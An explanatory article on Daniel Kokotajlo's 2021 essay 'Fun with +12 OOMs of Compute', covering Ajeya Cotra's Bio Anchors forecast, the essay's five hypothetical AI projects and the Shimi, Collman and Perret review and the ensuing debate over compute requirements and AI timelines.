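# The 2021 LessWrong review of Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"

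## What did Kokotajlo's post argue?

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* is an essay on forecasting artificial intelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 March 2021. He wrote it as part of a larger investigation for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The essay asks what researchers could have built with the AI methods of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster. Kokotajlo concluded that they would very probably have built AI that transforms the world. He argued that anyone who agrees should expect such AI sooner than the most detailed forecast of the day implied. Later in 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed the essay in the manner of academic peer review, and a dispute followed over its assumptions.

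A FLOP is one floating point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI model in total FLOP. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23. An order of magnitude (the OOM of the title) is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs of compute means a trillion times more. Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its internal design. Timelines are forecasts of when TAI will arrive, usually given as a probability for each date.

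### The forecast behind the essay

Kokotajlo was responding to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had circulated it in 2020 as a long report called "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors", or Bio Anchors for short. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Kokotajlo thought the report was the best writing available on timelines and disagreed with it mainly on one point.

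The report estimates the year in which some AI project could afford the computation to train a single transformative model. Cotra uses that year as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. She told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that it might come earlier if several specialised models did the job together, or later if data and training environments ran short.

The first and largest step is to estimate a training requirements distribution, a probability distribution over how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the knowledge of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for reference points in biology. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, one person growing up over 30 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra set the median for this "lifetime anchor" far higher, at 10^28, partly because the things people engineer tend to be less efficient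 than what evolution produced, and partly because a very low requirement would mean that existing systems should already have been transformative. The highest reference point is the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. About 10^21 creatures were alive at a time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm. Together they performed some 10^25 FLOP per second for about a billion years, or around 10^41 FLOP in total.

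The anchors that start from the size of the model lie between these two. Three of them assume a neural network on the scale of the human brain and differ in the "effective horizon length", which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, a game of StarCraft gives it after about ten minutes, and some tasks might take years. The longer the horizon, the more computation each data point requires.

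| Anchor | Guide to the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 15–20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
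| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10^38 | 15–20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in our ancestry | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The medians are Cotra's own. A 2022 summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI rounds some of them differently, by up to a factor of ten, and gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. Kokotajlo's tally of the same weights puts 35% on the anchors below the medium horizon and 35% above, which adds up only if those two figures are swapped. Either way, the middle of the distribution falls near the medium-horizon anchor, and the overall median is about 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo got that figure by holding a ruler to Cotra's graph, and would have been surprised if less than 45% or more than 55% of the probability were at or below 10^35.

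The second step shifts the whole distribution downward as methods improve. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain at between two and five orders of magnitude. She said she had studied this part least, and it is where the forecast later went most wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumed progress of about 30% a year with the roughly 200% that later data indicated.

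The third step estimates how much computation a project can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For any given year, the probability of TAI is the share of the lowered distribution that lies within the affordable amount. Epoch AI, in a later review of published timelines, reports the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by the end of the century.

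Kokotajlo had changed the settings in Cotra's report one at a time to see which disagreements mattered, and many did not. For example, Cotra expected hardware prices to fall more slowly than in the past. Kokotajlo was less sure, but even a full return to the old pace moved the median only to about 2045. The shape of the training requirements distribution mattered far more, and it is the subject of the essay.

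### The Compute Fairy

Few people have a feel for the difference between 10^31 and 10^35 FLOP, so Kokotajlo imagines a "Compute Fairy" who visits Earth in 2016 and makes all computers twelve orders of magnitude faster. The deep learning boom of the next five years then happens on these faster machines. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system from Google-owned DeepMind, and OpenAI's GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In this scenario, DeepMind and OpenAI each train something with 10^35. The many smaller projects in universities and companies go from about 10^20 FLOP to 10^32, and students' laptops have a trillion times more compute.

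An edit to the essay extends the gift to memory, bandwidth and "all the ingredients of compute". Faster processors alone would be of little use, because data could not reach them in time. Kokotajlo also asked readers to ignore side effects of the fairy's visit, such as a sudden interest in AI safety or a loss of incentive to invent parallel computing. The scenario is meant to change only the compute and keep the ideas of 2020 fixed.

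Kokotajlo then asked two questions. Question One was what AI projects could build in this world. He offered five answers, with the caveat that he is a philosopher and that real experts would design better versions.

### Five projects

OmegaStar is AlphaStar made 10^7 times larger, about the size of a human brain. (AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as a honeybee has synapses.) Larger models seem to need less data to reach a given level, so Kokotajlo estimated that OmegaStar could match AlphaStar at StarCraft for at most 10^30 FLOP. The project then gives it the same amount of practice on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online library. This takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which the post rounds to 10^34, "a mere 10%" of the budget. With the rest, OmegaStar learns to predict text, images and video from the whole internet, and chats with billions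 of people. The hope is that a network this large would learn general skills instead of a separate trick for each game. The post doesn't explain how general skills would change the world, but in reply to a reader's comment, Kokotajlo said he expected OmegaStar, like the next project on the list, to plan, understand its own situation, automate a significant part of the economy and speed up AI research.

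Amp(GPT-7) is built on GPT-7, an imagined language model that succeeds GPT-3. It has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points from the world's text, audio and video. Both figures are almost six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's, and by the scaling trends of the time, a model only four orders larger would already come close to the best possible performance at predicting text. "Amp" is short for amplification. Users write a large library of small functions that call GPT-7 to do things such as split a question into parts, search the web or score a text for accuracy. They combine these functions into "bureaucracies" that carry out long tasks. For example, a fact-checking function extracts the claims from an article, generates a search for each one and compares the results, and an article-writing function can call the fact-checker. The largest bureaucracy would be an agent that takes in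 news, makes plans, acts on them and leaves notes for its future self. An evolutionary search improves the design. It runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each (about three years, at a second per call), copies and varies the best, and repeats the process for 50,000 generations.

This is the only project whose compute requirements the essay works out in any detail. The usual rule for training is six FLOP per parameter per data point, which gives 6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP, six times the essay's figure of 10^34. For the search, a footnote multiplies 50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls by 10^17 parameters and again by six, which makes 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP. But the search only runs the model, so it skips the backward pass that training uses to adjust the parameters. A reader pointed out that the multiplier should therefore be two, and Kokotajlo thanked the reader for catching the error.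 The corrected total for the search is 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

| Stage | In the essay | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-7 | 10^34 | 6 × 10^34 |
| Evolutionary search | 1.5 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^34 |
| Total | 1.6 × 10^35 | 1.1 × 10^35 |

The two errors have opposite effects, and the corrected project fits within the fairy's 10^35 FLOP about as well as a rough sketch could. The same reader's second objection is more serious. The footnote counts each call as one token (a word or piece of a word), but even the simplest function may use up to about a thousand. At a thousand tokens per call, the search would require 5 × 10^37 FLOP. To stay within 10^35, the project would have to shrink the search by a factor of about a thousand, for instance by running 50 generations instead of 50,000. No one knows whether either number would be enough.

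Crystal Nights, a project named after a short story, is meant for the case where current neural networks lack some ingredient of intelligence that scaling can't supply. Researchers build a planet-sized virtual world, fill it with simple creatures whose bodies and minds vary widely, and let them evolve, for a billion simulated years if necessary. By Cotra's estimate, repeating evolution takes about 10^41 FLOP, so the project must be a million times more efficient than nature was. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the food that big brains need, letting parents pass on what they have learned, raising the mutation rate, and rewarding reasoning directly, with monoliths that hand out food to creatures that solve puzzles. Selection by people can be much faster than natural selection, as dog breeding shows. He estimated the saving only for the first of these shortcuts,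 at perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. His case for the remaining four or five orders of magnitude rests on the general idea that evolution is "pretty dumb" and a team of experts could beat it.

Skunkworks applies the compute to engineering. Its precedent is an evolutionary program that designed antennas carried by a NASA spacecraft in the 2000s. The program generated a shape, simulated its performance, altered it and tried again. On a mock-up of the craft, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a conventionally designed pair. Skunkworks would use a million times more compute on each simulation. The other factor of a million would go to testing 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo was unsure that this would be a big deal, but thought it might be transformative if it led to the design of nanomachines or the spread of weapons of mass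 destruction to small states and private groups.

The last project, Neuromorph, loosely copies the human brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed model of the neuron, takes 1.2 million FLOP per second for each cell, so simulating a whole brain with a virtual body takes about 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year. Researchers scan a brain as well as they can, fill in whatever the scan misses with random but biologically plausible detail, and run the result for a year to see if it learns anything. At first it would probably produce gibberish, but there is enough compute for 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains, and the search adjusts the wiring and the rules of the simulation as it goes. Success would mean producing something intelligent enough to matter, not a digital copy of the person scanned. In the comments, Kokotajlo rated Neuromorph the least likely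 of the five projects to succeed, though still more likely than not.

### Question Two

Question Two is how likely it is that TAI appears in the fairy's world by the end of 2020. Kokotajlo meant it as a concrete way to ask how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020's ideas. The two questions don't match exactly, because Skunkworks could change the world without anyone training a transformative model, and Amp(GPT-7) uses nearly half its compute to run an already trained model. A person could therefore, without contradiction, give Question Two a somewhat higher probability than the one that belongs in Cotra's distribution.

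Kokotajlo's answer was 90%. It was 99% on the "inside view", a judgement based on one's own understanding of the problem, without allowing for unknown errors or other people's opinions. Kokotajlo reasoned that five quite different research programmes each seemed likely to produce something transformative within five years, that other programmes surely exist, and that only one has to succeed. The only way to fail that Kokotajlo could describe was that TAI might need some special mental structure so rare that even the Crystal Nights search would miss it. Kokotajlo lowered the estimate from 99% to 90% because the higher figure was probably overconfident, and invited readers with lower numbers to explain what they had in mind.

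Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP implies a roughly 50% chance that 12 more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for transformative AI. The essay gives readers no reason to change their forecasts if they also put the chance at about 50% after considering the five projects. Readers whose estimates are closer to Kokotajlo's higher one should shift probability toward smaller amounts of compute, and so toward earlier dates.

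The essay's subtitle is "Big Timelines Crux Operationalized". A crux is a point of disagreement that would change a person's conclusion if it were settled the other way. In Kokotajlo's experience, the biggest crux in arguments about timelines was whether more compute alone would produce TAI. That question is too vague to argue about, because the answer is clearly yes if compute is unlimited. Kokotajlo therefore fixed the amount at 10^35 FLOP, so that each side has to give a probability that can be used directly in Cotra's model, and suggested 10^29 or 10^41 for groups who already agree about 10^35. Kokotajlo describes making the question precise as the essay's main contribution. The five projects are secondary and serve as "intuition pumps" for Kokotajlo's own answer.

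## Which assumptions did the reviewers question, and did the post make them?

The review came out of an experiment in peer review on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site linked to LessWrong for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Shimi thought that researchers there mostly commented on posts close to their own work, or used the comments to write down their own ideas. Neither gave an author what a good referee provides in an established field. On 16 February 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret asked readers to suggest posts for them to examine in depth. Their aim, according to *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, was to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment research would look like. They hoped to write guidelines for an official process eventually. The LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

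One reader warned that public reviews could be very uncomfortable for authors and might discourage them from writing. An organiser replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that notifying authors first would be good.

*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* appeared in late March 2021, about four weeks after Kokotajlo's essay. The three reviewers summarise the essay, test its argument while granting what they take to be its main assumption, and then question that assumption. They finish with ideas for further work and a discussion of where the essay belongs in alignment research. Shimi wrote the text, and Collman and Perret approved it, but Shimi warned that it was "bound to be slightly biased" towards his own perspective.

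### The scenarios

Granting the assumption, the reviewers mostly agreed with Kokotajlo. All three found the five projects worrying as possible routes to TAI. They also accepted that Cotra should probably shift the probability she places above 10^35 FLOP down towards that figure, though none had studied her report in detail.

They were less happy with how Kokotajlo had described the projects. He tended to take a known technique, apply it to a bigger model with all the data in existence, and leave the reader to assume that the result would be transformative. The works he linked to contained almost everything a reader would need to judge the projects, but he hadn't summarised enough of it for the essay to stand alone. The reviewers gave two examples, and Raemon, who organised a later LessWrong review of the posts of 2021, quoted both in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023).

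A reviewer thought that OmegaStar, the giant game-playing system, might need people to shape its reward function (the rule that scores its behaviour during training) by hand for each of its 30,000 games, because the reviewer remembered that people had done this for AlphaStar. After "a bit more research", the reviewers concluded that AlphaStar had instead learned a reward function by imitating human games, which would remove at least some of the difficulty. They thought Kokotajlo should have explained this.

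Their correction is mistaken. AlphaStar used human games to learn how to play, but didn't need them to learn its goal, because a StarCraft match ends in a win or a loss. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of game-playing systems, the developers used human games to set the network's initial parameters. They also gave it a summary of the first 20 buildings and units in a human player's opening, and assisted its learning with a measure of how far its choices differed from human ones. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning in a league, where it played against itself and other agents.

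People may therefore be more of a bottleneck than the reviewers concluded. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that imitation alone took AlphaStar to gold level, a middling rank, and that it reached Grandmaster, the top rank, only when training began with human demonstrations. Many games in the Steam library have no comparable archive of expert play, and some have no clear way to win. OmegaStar might still work, since reinforcement learning without demonstrations also produced a high level of play, and OmegaStar would have far more compute for trial and error. But the essay has no discussion of how the project would get a useful training signal from so many different games.

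As their other example, the reviewers asked why the project needed GPT-7, and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. Part of the answer is that a model with 10^17 parameters is about as large as the fairy's budget allows. But the reviewers were asking why a model of that size should be good at the tasks the project depends on. They could expect further leaps on tasks where GPT-3 or its predecessors had already made one, but they knew of no convincing argument that a later GPT would do well at other tasks. Kokotajlo did rely on tasks where GPT had already made a leap, but he did so through a link to a post that extrapolates GPT's performance, and a reader had to follow the link and reconstruct the argument.

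The footnotes to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* contain a little of the reasoning. There Kokotajlo quotes Lukas Finnveden, who had commented on a draft. Finnveden estimated that if progress continued as before, about 10^27 FLOP might be enough to match the error rate of paid online workers on the benchmarks closest to predicting the next word. For one of those benchmarks, slower progress would raise the figure to about 10^30. Both figures are far below 10^35, so they support the idea that GPT-7 would be very good with text. They are weaker evidence that its "bureaucracies" could plan and act as they would have to, and the reviewers' question about those abilities remains open.

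### The disputed premise

The reviewers mainly questioned whether anyone could obtain so much compute. They wrote that the essay's relevance "appears to rely mostly on the hypothesis" that 12 more orders of magnitude of compute, and of every other relevant resource, could plausibly arrive within a short time. Otherwise, they thought, Kokotajlo's argument would give no reason to expect TAI sooner.

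They pointed out that Kokotajlo never defends this hypothesis or even summarises a defence of it. A trillionfold increase seemed counterintuitive enough to them that its supporters should at least show it to be plausible, though they didn't treat the omission as strong evidence that the hypothesis was false. They thought a reader who knew only the essay would have no reason to update.

The reviewers also thought the post contradicted itself. Kokotajlo wanted to show what scaling could do without new ideas, but in their view he was assuming breakthroughs in hardware, since computers could hardly become a trillion times more powerful without them. They had looked quickly at the hardware forecast in Cotra's report. Almost all the improvement in speed seemed to come from technologies that did not yet work or could not yet be scaled up, and none looked capable of delivering as much as the forecast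 required.

The reviewers argued that the edit extending the fairy's gift to memory and bandwidth made the problem worse, because bandwidth grows far more slowly than compute. ("I forgot about memory!" Kokotajlo told a reader who had named memory and disks as the new bottlenecks.) Even if there were a good case for a trillionfold increase in compute, the same increase in bandwidth would be much less probable. The reviewers thought it reasonable to reply that the projects might not need that much bandwidth, but said Kokotajlo would then have to estimate how much of each resource they do need and argue that people could get it soon.

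The essay might even have the opposite of its intended effect if nobody could defend the hypothesis. If the most convincing routes to TAI with current methods all require more compute than will be available for decades, some readers might expect TAI later than they had before, or at least later than Kokotajlo did.

The reviewers hedged this part of their case more than any other. In a paragraph marked "very important note", they said they hadn't studied Cotra's report in full and that it might contain a convincing answer. They added that Cotra considered the hardware forecast under-informed.

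Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers in the comments and replied, "The thing you think this post assumes, this post does not actually assume." He didn't believe the assumption either, as he did not expect the world to get anywhere close to 12 more orders of magnitude of compute soon.

His explanation is based on Cotra's model, which separates the training requirements distribution from the forecast of how quickly compute grows. The thought experiment is only about the distribution, so the fairy's gift doesn't have to be feasible, and it doesn't matter that bandwidth grows slowly. If a higher answer to Question Two moves some probability onto amounts of compute that people will reach soon, TAI becomes more likely in the near future even if nobody ever trains a model with 10^35 FLOP.

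Kokotajlo had a similar exchange under the essay itself. The researcher Abram Demski asked how the argument was affected by news that the rapid growth in compute for the largest AI training runs had stalled. Demski calculated that 12 orders of magnitude would take roughly 75 years if compute returned to its older, slower trend. Kokotajlo answered that the trend was "irrelevant to this post", because the essay is about how much compute would be enough, not how fast the world gets there.

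Kokotajlo is right that his essay poses the extra compute as a hypothetical and doesn't predict it. When a reader listed the physical limits that the fairy would have to break, he answered, "I did say it was magic." The limits are real. One commenter calculated that 10^35 FLOP would take about 19 times the electricity that the United States generates in a year, even on a computer as efficient as physics allows, assuming that each operation erases a million bits. The reviewers' scepticism would be justified if Kokotajlo had offered the hypothesis as a prediction about hardware.

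The charge of contradiction also depends on treating all 12 orders of magnitude as hardware improvements, which Cotra's forecast doesn't do. Kokotajlo told another reader that Cotra expects the equivalent of +12 OOMs around 2050. In her forecast, algorithmic progress contributes about as much as cheaper computation, and higher spending adds at most five orders of magnitude. She assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which over 30 years reduces it by a factor of about 4,000, or 3.6 orders of magnitude.

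| Source of the increase by 2050 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 3.6 |
| Better algorithms | about 3.6 |
| Higher spending | up to 5 |
| Total | about 12 |

Less than a third of the total comes from cheaper hardware. That part might still require new chip technology, but the forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming a trillion times better.

A weaker version of the objection still holds, because Kokotajlo's short timelines depend on some increase in compute being obtainable soon. If compute stopped growing, revising the distribution of training requirements would bring TAI closer only if algorithms improved. He told Demski he was "quite confident" that if six more orders of magnitude would be enough with the ideas of 2020, TAI would arrive by 2030. He mostly deferred to Cotra on the growth of compute, though he thought spending might rise faster than she expected.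 The reviewers could fairly have asked him to defend the 2030 claim and to estimate whether memory and bandwidth would keep up with a millionfold increase, part of it supplied by algorithms, rather than a trillionfold one.

### What Shimi conceded

Shimi reread the essay after Kokotajlo's reply and found one source of the misunderstanding. Kokotajlo had written that the distribution should have the bulk of its mass "by the 10^35 mark". Shimi had read "at the 10^35 mark", which would concentrate the probability around an amount of compute that is far out of reach. Kokotajlo's wording also includes every smaller amount, down to what companies could afford within a few years.

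The reviewers got this right in their own summary, where they describe most of the probability as falling at that point "or before". They make the mistake only later, when they discuss whether the essay is relevant. The number in the title had also drawn Shimi's attention to +12 OOMs.

Shimi agreed that the reviewers had misunderstood parts of the essay, but thought their objection remained in another form. In his view, Kokotajlo no longer had to show that +12 OOMs was obtainable soon, but did have to show why examples set at +12 OOMs should change anyone's mind about, say, +6. Shimi compared the essay to a plan for making something with 10^12 dollars, which gives no reason to think that 10^6 dollars would be enough. If the cheaper version would work, Shimi argued, the author should describe that one.

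This objection is better than the original because it concerns a step that Kokotajlo's argument does contain. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had said little about how to spread the probability below 10^35. He had only worked out what would follow if the distribution kept the same shape as in Cotra's forecast. A long exchange about probability dealt with whether evidence about +12 OOMs should affect the estimate for +6 at all.

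Kokotajlo also said he had good reasons for writing about 12 orders of magnitude instead of six. Shimi replied that these belonged in the essay, since readers would otherwise infer that he couldn't make the case for six. Kokotajlo later told a different reviewer that one reason was his unease about sketching designs for general AI on the internet, and that he had been careful to choose designs that needed +12 OOMs and not +6. So the essay's lack of designs needing less compute is poor evidence that he had none in mind, but it leaves readers with nothing to evaluate at the scale that matters most for the next decade.

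### The dispute returns in 2023

LessWrong's users review older posts each year and vote on which have lasting value. They reviewed the posts of 2021 in the winter of 2022–23. Raemon's announcement, *The 2021 Review Phase*, asked whether the posts were "actually good" and how their authors could improve them. In early 2023, Raemon recommended reading the full review by Shimi, Collman and Perret, and quoted its passage on hardware breakthroughs along with the two examples about AlphaStar and GPT-7.

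Kokotajlo replied in what he called a "long rant". He respected the reviewers and was honoured by their attention, but felt "some dismay" that a review he thought had missed the point was being presented as useful. He had stated near the start of the essay that the crux was its main contribution. The case for short timelines was secondary, and even that didn't depend on anyone obtaining that much compute.

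The complaint is a little too strong. The reviewers did notice the main contribution, and in their conclusion they credited Kokotajlo with "operationalizing a crux for the timeline debate". It was reasonable for them to judge the essay's relevance by its effect on timelines, since Kokotajlo had drawn a conclusion about timelines from it, but they were wrong about what his conclusion required.

Kokotajlo accepted part of the blame, because he had relied on readers being somewhat familiar with Cotra's model and hadn't explained in enough detail why it doesn't matter whether the world ever reaches +12 OOMs. After talking to Shimi in 2021, he had written a separate document, the "Master Argument", which sets out the model and shows how a higher answer to Question Two leads to earlier dates. He wrote that more of this should have been in the essay. He also agreed with another critic that much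 more could be said about why +12 OOMs would probably be enough. These admissions support the reviewers' complaint that the essay doesn't stand alone, as does the fact that three careful readers, all sympathetic to the scenarios, failed to reconstruct the central inference from it.

In the comments on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Raemon then agreed that the reviewers' claim about obtaining +12 OOMs "isn't a fair characterization" of the essay, and said the recommendation would ideally have taken account of the exchange between Kokotajlo and Shimi. Raemon still valued the review, mostly for its attention to the details of the examples, and thought that reviewers should sometimes write things that authors dislike.

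### Further work, and a disagreement among the reviewers

The reviewers mainly asked for research to support the premise they thought Kokotajlo needed, either by extracting the argument from Cotra's report or by making a new one. Once that premise is dropped, their next request matters most. They wrote that if people can defend only a smaller increase in compute, someone should look for scenarios that use only that much. Addressing Shimi's remaining objection would take the same work. The reviewers also wanted fuller versions of the existing scenarios, with estimates of the other resources each would need and the bottlenecks it might meet.

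The reviewers disagreed about what kind of contribution the essay makes. Shimi divided alignment research into three tasks: working out which AIs people are most likely to build, deciding what it means for an AI to behave well, and finding out how to make those AIs behave that way. He placed the essay firmly in the first. He read Kokotajlo as arguing that the AI to worry about is prosaic AGI, meaning general AI built by scaling up current machine learning methods without fundamentally new ideas.

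Collman and Perret were less sure, since an argument about when people will build transformative AI isn't obviously an argument about what kind they will build. They suggested that the essay looked more like a warning to people who think transformative AI will require better algorithms. That is close to Kokotajlo's own account of the crux, but the two readings overlap. If scaling current methods would be enough, and people can scale them sooner than they can find new ones, then the first transformative systems will probably be scaled-up versions of current AI. Kokotajlo's thought experiment addresses the first condition, but judging the second requires forecasts of compute and algorithmic progress.

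## What timelines does the argument imply?

In a footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answers 80% to Question Two should expect TAI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra did. About half of Cotra's training requirements distribution lies at or below 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo raises that share to 80% without changing the shape of the curve below 10^35, which multiplies every probability in that range by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Cotra's forecast reaches 30% a little after 2040. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 48%, so the new median is also a little after 2040, compared with a little after 2050 in Cotra's forecast.

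Other answers to Question Two work the same way. The last column applies each factor to the 10% chance that Cotra's forecast gave for TAI by 2031.

| Answer to Question Two | Factor | Cotra's old percentile that becomes the median | Chance of TAI by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50th | 10% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 31st | 16% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 28th | 18% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 25th | 20% |

Cotra already put half of her probability below 10^35 FLOP, so even an answer of 100% to Question Two can only double her probabilities of TAI by early dates. Anyone who thinks TAI is more likely than not by 2030 needs further reasons.

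Kokotajlo called the estimate conservative. His own answer was 90%, and simple rescaling leaves an "obviously silly" cliff at 10^35, where the probability suddenly drops. A realistic curve would start to fall well before that point, shifting some of the 80% to smaller amounts of compute and earlier dates.

He also added the condition "all else equal", which covers the rest of Cotra's model: the price of computation, spending and algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo expected all three to change somewhat faster than Cotra did, at least in the near term. Years later, he recalled changing each setting in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. If he remembered correctly, their disagreement about Question Two explains only about half of the 20-year difference between their timelines.

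The calculation is also approximate because it treats a percentile of the compute distribution as a percentile of the forecast by year, but Cotra lets the compute requirement fall at different speeds for different anchors.

### Does +12 say anything about +6?

The footnote assumes that a reader who becomes more confident that 10^35 FLOP is enough should become more confident about every smaller amount, in the same proportion. Shimi, Collman and Kokotajlo debated this at length in the comments on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, after Shimi objected that a plan costing 10^12 dollars is no evidence that 10^6 dollars would be enough.

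Kokotajlo answered with an example about a bridge. Someone hears that a town is building a bridge and thinks it could need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. They then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, which rules out the highest guesses. They should renormalise by scaling up the probabilities of all the remaining guesses in proportion, so 10^2 and 10^3 tons become more likely too, rather than just 10^4 and 10^5. In the same way, Kokotajlo argued, evidence that TAI won't take more than 12 extra orders of magnitude should raise the probability of every number from one to 12.

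He admitted that real evidence is messier. For example, his figures for Crystal Nights, the simulated evolution project, probably also show that a version with only six extra orders of magnitude of compute would fail.

Shimi agreed that this is how updating works but thought it left out a step. Beliefs about how much compute prosaic AGI would take can be separate from beliefs about whether prosaic AGI will come first. A reader who doubts that scaling current methods will be the first route to TAI could accept the five projects and revise their estimate of the compute needed without changing their mind about that.

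Collman's objection was more general. Suppose someone gives a particular approach a 20% chance of working with at most five more orders of magnitude of compute, then learns that a different approach would almost certainly work with 12. If this isn't evidence about the first approach, their estimate for it should stay at about 20%, even though they have ruled out many of the alternatives.

Collman illustrated the point with a game. A player tosses two fair coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. The player then sees that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two chances to total 100% gives 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for 2. But the second coin can't affect the first, so the right answer is 50% for each.

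| First coin | Second coin | Score | Before | After seeing the second coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Tails | Tails | 3 | 25% | 0% |

Kokotajlo pointed out that renormalising works if it is done over the full list of coin outcomes instead of over scores, because the evidence is about the coins. Seeing heads on the second coin eliminates a score of 3 and also half of the ways to score 1, and scaling up the two remaining outcomes gives 50% each. He then asked whether the essay similarly treats the low-compute hypotheses, implicitly ruling out some of the ways in which a small amount of compute could be enough.

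Most of Collman's probability that TAI would need fewer than four more orders of magnitude of compute came from worlds where current methods scale surprisingly well because several improvements reinforce each other in ways nobody has predicted. In those worlds, TAI was already very unlikely to need more than 12, so the essay could shift little probability to lower amounts. Collman made an off-the-cuff guess that such effects accounted for 80% of the low-compute probability and ordinary scaling for the other 20%. If the essay raises only the ordinary part by Kokotajlo's factor of 1.6, a 10% chance becomes 11.2%. Full renormalising would apply the factor to the whole 10%, giving 16%.

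Kokotajlo replied that ordinary scaling isn't confined to large amounts of compute. He could have written a similar essay about nine more orders of magnitude, or six, and each would have been only somewhat less convincing than the last. He added that the case for 12 is nearly as strong for 11 and 10, so a reader who accepts it should also take probability away from the top of the range, which leaves more for the low end. Collman agreed "entirely" with this point, but still expected that for some readers the range from five to eight would gain more probability than the range from one to four.

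The two ended with fairly similar views. Kokotajlo conceded that readers aren't completely ignorant of how the evidence affects each hypothesis, but thought most people should still update roughly as he had described. Collman thought the low range should gain some probability, but less than full renormalising would give it, and wasn't sure how much. Kokotajlo said they were arguing in circles and suggested a call.

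Collman is right that renormalising needs a justification, and the essay doesn't give one. How much a reader should update depends on why they thought a small amount of compute might be enough. A reader who simply spread their uncertainty over many orders of magnitude is like the person guessing about the bridge, while one who was counting on a lucky discovery is closer to the player with the coins. The objection matters more for forecasts about 2030 than for Kokotajlo's figure of 2040, because the nearest dates depend on the smallest amounts of compute.

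### The argument against steep distributions

Kokotajlo also gave an argument for taking +6 seriously that doesn't depend on how anyone updates. He asked what a person's distribution must look like if they put about 80% on 12 or fewer extra orders of magnitude but want to put as little as possible on six or fewer.

Kokotajlo drew the distribution most favourable to long timelines that he could. It has a 1% chance that TAI takes one more order of magnitude of compute, 2% that it takes two, and so on up to 12% for 12, which adds up to 78%. The first six add up to 21%, and he expected the world to gain six orders of magnitude by 2030, so even a reader reluctant to accept short timelines should give TAI about a 20% chance by then.

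Kokotajlo thought the drawing was already implausible. It leaves 22% for everything above 12 orders of magnitude, and he reserved 2% of that for the possibility that even repeating evolution would fail. If 13 got 11% and 14 got 9%, nothing would be left for 15. The curve therefore has to climb slowly for 12 steps and then fall sharply, and he saw no reason to be so much more confident in 11 than in 13. He thought the range up to six should have about as much probability as the range from seven to 12. With his own answer of 90%, that would put about 45% on six or fewer.

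Shimi thought a sharp fall after 12 orders of magnitude could make sense. If all five projects failed with so much compute, something about the problem must be fundamentally hard for current methods, and one more order of magnitude would be unlikely to help. Shimi warned that this reasoning might be "completely wrong", but it reasonably explains why a distribution might have a gap, with some probability on amounts people can imagine using and the rest on vastly larger amounts. It doesn't explain why the fall should begin at exactly 12. If the projects would work nearly as well with 10, the fall should begin earlier, and more of the 80% must be in the lower range.

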